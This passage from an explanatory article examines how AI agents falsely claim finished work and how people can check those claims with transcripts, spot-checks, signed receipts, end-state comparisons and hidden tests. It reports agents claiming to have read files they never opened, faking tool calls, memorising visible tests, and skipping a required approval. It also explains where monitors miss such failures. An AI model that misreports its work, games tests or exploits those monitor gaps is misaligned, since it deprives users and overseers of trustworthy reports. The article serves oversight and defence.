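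An AI's stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms, as long as it varies with error and users learn how to read it. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used an AI's stated confidence to judge whether it had correctly identified the most common colour of dot. One group, whose AI was overconfident, accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds but 19% in the last ten, because they had learned to treat a moderately confident answer as probably wrong. When higher confidence meant a lower chance of being right, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern.

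People learned under close to ideal conditions. They saw whether the answer was right after each of 50 rounds, and the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect user could have judged 97% of them correctly. Real models' confidence is much less informative, and people who use agents seldom get such feedback.

The benefit disappeared when people saw a real model's own uncertainty estimates. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. The interface showed the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or individual words, or showed no uncertainty.

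| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% |

None of the displays led people to accept fewer wrong answers or made them more accurate overall. When shown uncertainty for each step, people checked less. They opened a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any uncertainty display, and searched the web less. They also felt less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues had deliberately left the model's estimates unadjusted, including its overconfidence in wrong answers. They suggest this and the difficulty of the questions as reasons for the result.

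The wording of a statement of uncertainty may affect how much users rely on an answer. In a 2024 experiment, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026), in *Keeping Agents Honest*, studied phrases like this in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They argue that the phrases motivate users to verify answers, and they report positive effects on the user's experience. People who checked an answer through the agent's own explanations reported lower trust and reliance than people who checked its sources, but found the process more seamless. If users chose how to check, those who already had more doubts may have questioned the agent more, which could explain their lower trust. These findings are about trust and experience, so they don't show whether the checks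 caught errors. When an agent reports on work it has done, its own explanation would be easier to consult than the work itself, but would be weaker evidence.

*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) found that people relied less on an AI's predictions when they saw how uncertain the predictions were, but lower reliance isn't necessarily an improvement.

### Hiding doubtful content

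Developers can also act on uncertainty before the user sees the answer. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed ChatGPT-written biographies to 148 IBM employees, and 43% of the facts in the biographies were wrong. Participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

| Treatment of the biography | Correct judgements | Trust in the system (1–5) |
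|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 78% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Removing false content or making it vague clearly worked better than highlighting it. Their advantage over leaving the biography unchanged was smaller and could be due to chance. None of the treatments clearly changed how often people opened the Wikipedia page.

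The poor result for highlighting is surprising, because human annotators had labelled every fact and Do and Geyer assumed that the labels were right. An automatic system would sometimes hide true facts and leave false ones in place, but users might trust it just as much. The two best treatments gave people a more accurate text, so the higher trust was at least partly deserved, but they didn't make people better at detecting errors.

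Omitting a doubtful claim or making it less specific works better for facts than for reports of work. A biography that says someone moved abroad "in the 1950s" instead of giving a wrong year loses only a detail. But if an agent that hasn't read every file deletes "I read all 240 files" and leaves the rest of its review, the reader will still assume it read them all, and the report becomes what Smyth and colleagues class as a misleading omission. Changing the sentence to "I reviewed the files" has the same problem. An honest report has to say that some files weren't read.

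### How often and where to interrupt

The argument for fewer prompts is that reviewers tire. In the modelling study *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a reviewer who tires does best when the system refers only some of the risky-looking actions, because each extra prompt makes the next approval less careful. The study simulated the reviewer, so the right number of prompts for real people remains unknown. Frequent prompts can also lead users to turn them off altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Salerno and colleagues point out that a system that learns from such clicks may mistake fatigue for a preference.

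The argument for keeping human approval is that users know what they wanted. If the model in Yan's experiment had blocked every action it referred to a person, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, but also three of the eleven that the tasks required. People approved those three about 89% of the time and the unrequested ones 46% of the time, so they were lenient but could tell the difference to some extent. Automated checks also make mistakes. Anthropic's missed 11% of the dangerous commands in its experiment, and the company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

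It seems better to check routine commands automatically first and reserve human approval for actions that are hard to undo or that depend on what the user meant, such as spending money, sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be reversed. Asking people to approve a plan lets them decide in terms they understand, but the plan shows only what the agent intends to do.

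When an agent reports finished work, the best time to interrupt the user is after the agent stops and before the user merges the code or signs off the appendix. Users would soon click past a fixed reminder that agents make mistakes. An alert that appeared only when the agent claimed to have read a file it never opened, and that named the file, would be rarer and quicker to check, though none of these experiments tested one.

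## Checking a claimed action against independent evidence

An alert that names an unopened file must be based on evidence of which files the agent opened. That evidence can come from the agent, from the program that runs it, or from the website, database or folder where the work was supposed to happen. The less the agent contributed to the evidence, the less a false report by the agent can distort it.

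| Evidence | Who produces it | False claims it can expose | False claims it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to "did you really do it?" | The agent, afterwards | Those it admits | Those it repeats | One message |
| Written summary | The agent | Those that contradict themselves or what the reader knows | Any that are consistent and plausible | A few minutes' reading |
| Recorded tool calls | The program that runs the agent | Actions it never attempted | Actions that failed or changed the wrong thing | Access to the record, and a search |
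| Signed receipt | The same program, using a key the model doesn't have | Invented calls and wrong counts | Misleading descriptions | Building the system, then milliseconds |
| End state | The shop, database or file system | Missing, wrong and unrequested changes | Reading and other work that changes nothing | Knowing what the result should be |

The order reflects independence. Which evidence is most useful depends on the claim.

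### The agent's own account

Asking the agent takes almost no effort, and an admission is a good reason to look further. An assurance is much less useful, as Guinzburg found when ChatGPT replied that it was reading "every word". In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), researchers described situations to models and asked how they would behave. The answers barely predicted what the models did (a correlation of 0.04), and the models understated their harmful behaviour. This is only indirect evidence, because the models were predicting their behaviour, whereas an agent reporting a finished action has its transcript to draw on.

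Asking an agent to review its own work has also had mixed results. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, coding agents tried to improve a score they could see, and the researchers also measured performance in more realistic use. Some agents had to reread their history after each improvement and consider whether they were exploiting the score. This review cut the share of runs with only apparent gains from 78.5% to 59.1% on tasks about speeding up code for graphics chips, but the share rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on ten algorithm problems.

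The written summary is worth reading in full because it may mention a gap that a user who skims to the conclusion could miss. However, most of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench did not mention any gaps.

### The recorded tool calls

A record of tool calls can show that an agent never attempted an action it claimed to have taken. If the record contains no command that ran the tests, the agent didn't run them. The record is less useful for judging how well the agent did something. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs that touched every file, the agent received less than half of the lines, so a user who found every file in the record could still overestimate how much the agent had read.

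The user also needs the full transcript or a trace that omits nothing relevant, and people find even ordinary traces long and hard to follow. The agent must not be able to falsify this record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR into an incident in which agents being tested hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a grader to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

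### Spot-checking the record

A user can test a claim about many files without reading the whole record. When Claude Fable 5 audited the billing service, it reported reading the full source but left 59 of the 100 files untouched. Suppose a user picks three of the 100 files at random and looks for each in the transcript. The chance that all three are among the 41 the agent touched is

41/100 × 40/99 × 39/98 ≈ 0.07

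so the user has a 93% chance of finding at least one untouched file. One is enough to refute the claim.

Small gaps are much harder to find this way.

| Files never opened, of 100 | Chance that three lookups find one | Lookups needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 93% | 3 |
| 20 | 49% | 10 |
| 5 | 14% | 37 |
| 1 | 3% | 90 |

Three successful lookups make a huge gap unlikely, but they don't show that the agent read everything. Claude Opus 5's review of the payments program left 46 of 221 modules unopened, a gap that three lookups would have exposed about half the time and ten about 91% of the time. A developer who can write a short script can look up all the files at once instead of sampling.

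The user, not the agent, should choose the files after the report arrives. It is safest to search the tool results for a distinctive line from each file, not just its name.

The user has to check the record rather than ask the agent, because the question can prompt the agent to do what it had only claimed to do. If the user asks whether it read the file on refunds, the agent may open the file then, answer truthfully that it has read it, and quote a line as proof. The original report would still have been false. For the same reason, the user should count only tool results from before the agent's final report.

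### Receipts that the model can't forge

A tool receipt turns an entry in the record into something a program can match with a sentence in the agent's message. Basu built a system of this kind, called NabaOS. The runtime, which is the program that carries out the model's tool requests, issues the receipts. The model can't issue any. The process has six steps:

1. The user makes a request, such as "check my email for messages from Alice".
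2. The runtime runs the email search and creates a receipt. It contains an identification number, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few extracted facts, such as the sender. It also contains a hash of the request and another of the output. A hash is a short code computed from data, which changes if the data change.
3. The runtime gives the model the search output and the receipt's number, but not the secret key it used to sign the receipt.
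4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as, for example, direct tool output, an inference or a statement that nothing was found. It also cites the receipt that supports the claim.
5. A checking program finds the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the stored count and facts. For a claim that nothing was found, it checks that the count is zero. For an inference, it checks only that the facts the inference rests on are there.
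6. The user sees the answer with trust labels, which range from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

The runtime computes the signature from the key and five fields: the receipt's number, the tool's name, the time and the two hashes. Without the key, the model can't produce a valid signature for a call that never happened. Basu writes that changing the number of results would also invalidate the signature, but the published formula leaves out that number and the extracted facts. Someone who suspected that the number had been changed would have to recount the results in the original output, which the signed hash protects.

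In Basu's example, "you have three emails from Alice about the deadline", a receipt can confirm that the search ran and returned three emails from Alice, but not that they are about the deadline. One might mention the deadline in passing while the other two are about something else, and Basu acknowledges that a subtly misleading paraphrase can escape the check. The count also doesn't prove that Alice sent only three emails on the subject, since a search limited to the past week would miss any older ones.

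Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood.

| Planted falsehood | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
| A source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

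Basu reports that the system detected 91% of the falsehoods overall, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The 91% doesn't quite match the table. Each kind of falsehood appeared 200 times, so the overall rate should be the average of the six detection rates, which is 87%.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where most responses are presumably sound. If 50 of 1,000 responses contained a falsehood, the system would catch about 45 of them and also flag 38 of the 950 sound ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

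None of the planted falsehoods was a claim to have finished a long job. Receipts could help check such claims too, since a program with a list of the 240 proofs could look for a receipt covering each one. Someone would have to build that comparison, because checking the receipts a message cites doesn't reveal required calls that were never made. Receipts also can't correct a tool that returns wrong data, and users can't add them to a product if its developer hasn't done so.

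### Valid calls and a wrong end state

In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks a support agent to add a quiet-room preference to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in.

ThinkingBox is a test environment for catching such failures. It gives an agent a set of business records, tools for changing them and a simulated customer who answers questions. When the agent stops, a program compares the records with those a correct run should leave. The agent may take any route to that result. The benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempts every task 20 times, starting from fresh records each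 time.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, examined 121,680 attempts by 12 models, of which 79,853 failed. They counted how many of the failures would have looked finished to an observer who didn't check the records.

| What the observer sees | Share of failed runs that fit |
|---|---|
| The agent signalled that it was done and asked no question | 84.9% |
| It had also made a call that changes records | 80.9% |
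| Its last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

At least 56% of the runs that met the last description had failed, even assuming that all 41,827 successful runs also met it. That figure reflects the mix of models, some of which rarely succeeded, so it doesn't describe the best agents.

These rates don't measure false reporting, because an agent that says it can't make a change and then stops has also signalled that it is done. The observer is also deliberately weak, looking only at the end of the run. On average across models, in 80% of failures the agent never recovered from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an empty search. Someone who read the whole log would see many of these problems, but would also have to work out which ones mattered. Claude Opus 5 completed two-thirds of its attempts despite averaging 1.7 tool errors per attempt across all its attempts.

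Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* stresses that 98.95% of failed runs left the database in the wrong state. This is close to true by definition, because the comparison with the expected database largely decided which runs had failed. The breakdown of faults is more informative: 78% of failures had a wrong value in a field, 43% had a change the agent made without being asked, and 25% lacked a required change (many runs had more than one fault). A user who checks only for the requested change would miss the unrequested ones. The comparison is also strict, so a missing tag on a support ticket can fail a run that a customer would be happy with.

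In another task, a traveller wants to swap a suite for a cheaper room, which company policy allows only after a manager approves. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval and told the traveller it was done. That report was true, and checking the booking would have confirmed it. The test caught the failure only because its authors had written the policy into the expected records. An end-state check therefore depends on the checker knowing what the end state should be.

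One successful check is also weak evidence that the next run will succeed. Claude Opus 5 completed 241 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts and 106 on none. On the remaining 160 it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so a user who stopped checking after one success would eventually accept a failure.

An agent can reach the correct end state and still give a false account of how it got there. Advani cites work by Cao and others, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27% to 78% of customer-service runs that a benchmark had scored as successes. If an agent reports that it verified a customer's identity before issuing a refund, the refund looks the same whether or not it did, so checking the claim requires the record of the agent's calls.

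### Tests that pass while the software fails

Developers usually check a program by running tests, but whether it passes depends on which tests exist. *AI Agents Lie About Being Done* (Hinshelwood, 2026) describes an agent that reported every task complete when half the tests were missing.

An agent that can see the tests may also write code that works on those tests and little else. In SpecBench, a "compiler" that had memorised its test inputs passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure discarded it because the memorising version scored higher on the visible tests.

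Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built parts that worked separately but not together. One SQL database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't use columns from a join of two tables.

Showing the agent more tests didn't reliably narrow the gap between its results on visible and hidden tests. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler task, so it is safer to keep some tests hidden.

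The hidden tests should also cover different kinds of behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision. The compiler passes a public suite of more than 900 test programs, all of them valid. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject.

### A second model as the reviewer

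Many developers have another model review an agent's work. A reviewer that only reads gathers no new evidence, so its verdict depends on what it reads and how well it interprets that material. In Advani's study, the judging models rated completeness on a scale from 0 to 1 and scored runs that contained confident phrases such as "successfully updated" 0.27 to 0.36 higher, whatever the outcome.

Removing the wording didn't solve the problem. On AppWorld, judges that saw only the sequence of tool calls scored at most 0.54, where guessing scores 0.5. They tended to treat a long sequence as a sign of success, even when told that an agent that only reads data can't have changed anything. A simple classifier trained on runs with known outcomes scored 0.95. Across the two benchmarks, such classifiers found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flagged the same number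 of runs for human review. But the classifiers need past runs whose true outcomes someone has established. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better.

Other results are more mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite one benchmark on which GPT-5.2 detected 63% of the runs where an agent had gamed its tests, and another on which model judges detected such gaming better than hidden tests did.

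Models that review claims can also flag too many. To check their simulated customers, Li and colleagues had two models label 19,390 customer messages for unsupported claims and debate any disagreements. Two people then reviewed a sample. They agreed with the models on all 60 messages the models had passed, but each confirmed only about half of the 60 the models had flagged. The models' task was smaller than judging a whole run, since they compared one short message with a limited set of evidence. For action reports too, it is probably better to give a second model one claim and the relevant part of the record, and to have a person review what it flags.

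### Two procedures

For someone who doesn't program:

1. Before the job, tell the agent not to guess and to report anything it couldn't do. (Tested: in experiments by Guo and colleagues, this reduced concealed failures but didn't eliminate them.)
2. Afterwards, open whatever the job should have changed, such as the booking, the shopping cart or the folder of sent mail. Use its own website or app, and look for changes you didn't request as well as those you did. (Partly tested: programs catch failures this way, but nobody has measured how well people do.)
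3. If the job was to read or search, open the list of steps, pick three items at random and look for each. Do this before asking the agent anything else. (Reasoned: the odds follow from the arithmetic, but no known experiment has had users try it.)
4. If the product shows no such list, treat "I read everything" as unconfirmed, and read for yourself the parts where a mistake would cost most. (Reasoned.)

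For a developer:

1. Store the transcript where the agent can't edit it. As Hinshelwood advises, make a run that stopped early report that it stopped, so that nobody mistakes it for a finished one. (Reasoned.)
2. Have a program compare the list of files the job covers with the tool results from before the final message. (Partly tested: Smyth and colleagues measured coverage with a program like this, but nobody has tested it as an everyday safeguard.)
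3. Run the tests yourself. Include some that the agent has never seen, that combine features and that supply invalid input. (Tested: hidden tests exposed failures in SpecBench that the visible ones had missed.)
4. Compare the final records with the expected ones, including records that should not have changed. (Tested, on simulated business tasks.)
5. If you control the runtime, issue signed receipts and check the agent's claims against them. (Tested, on artificial scenarios only.)
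6. Use a trained classifier or a second model to decide which runs a person should examine, not to approve work. (Partly tested: classifiers did well on benchmark runs, while the results for second models conflict.)
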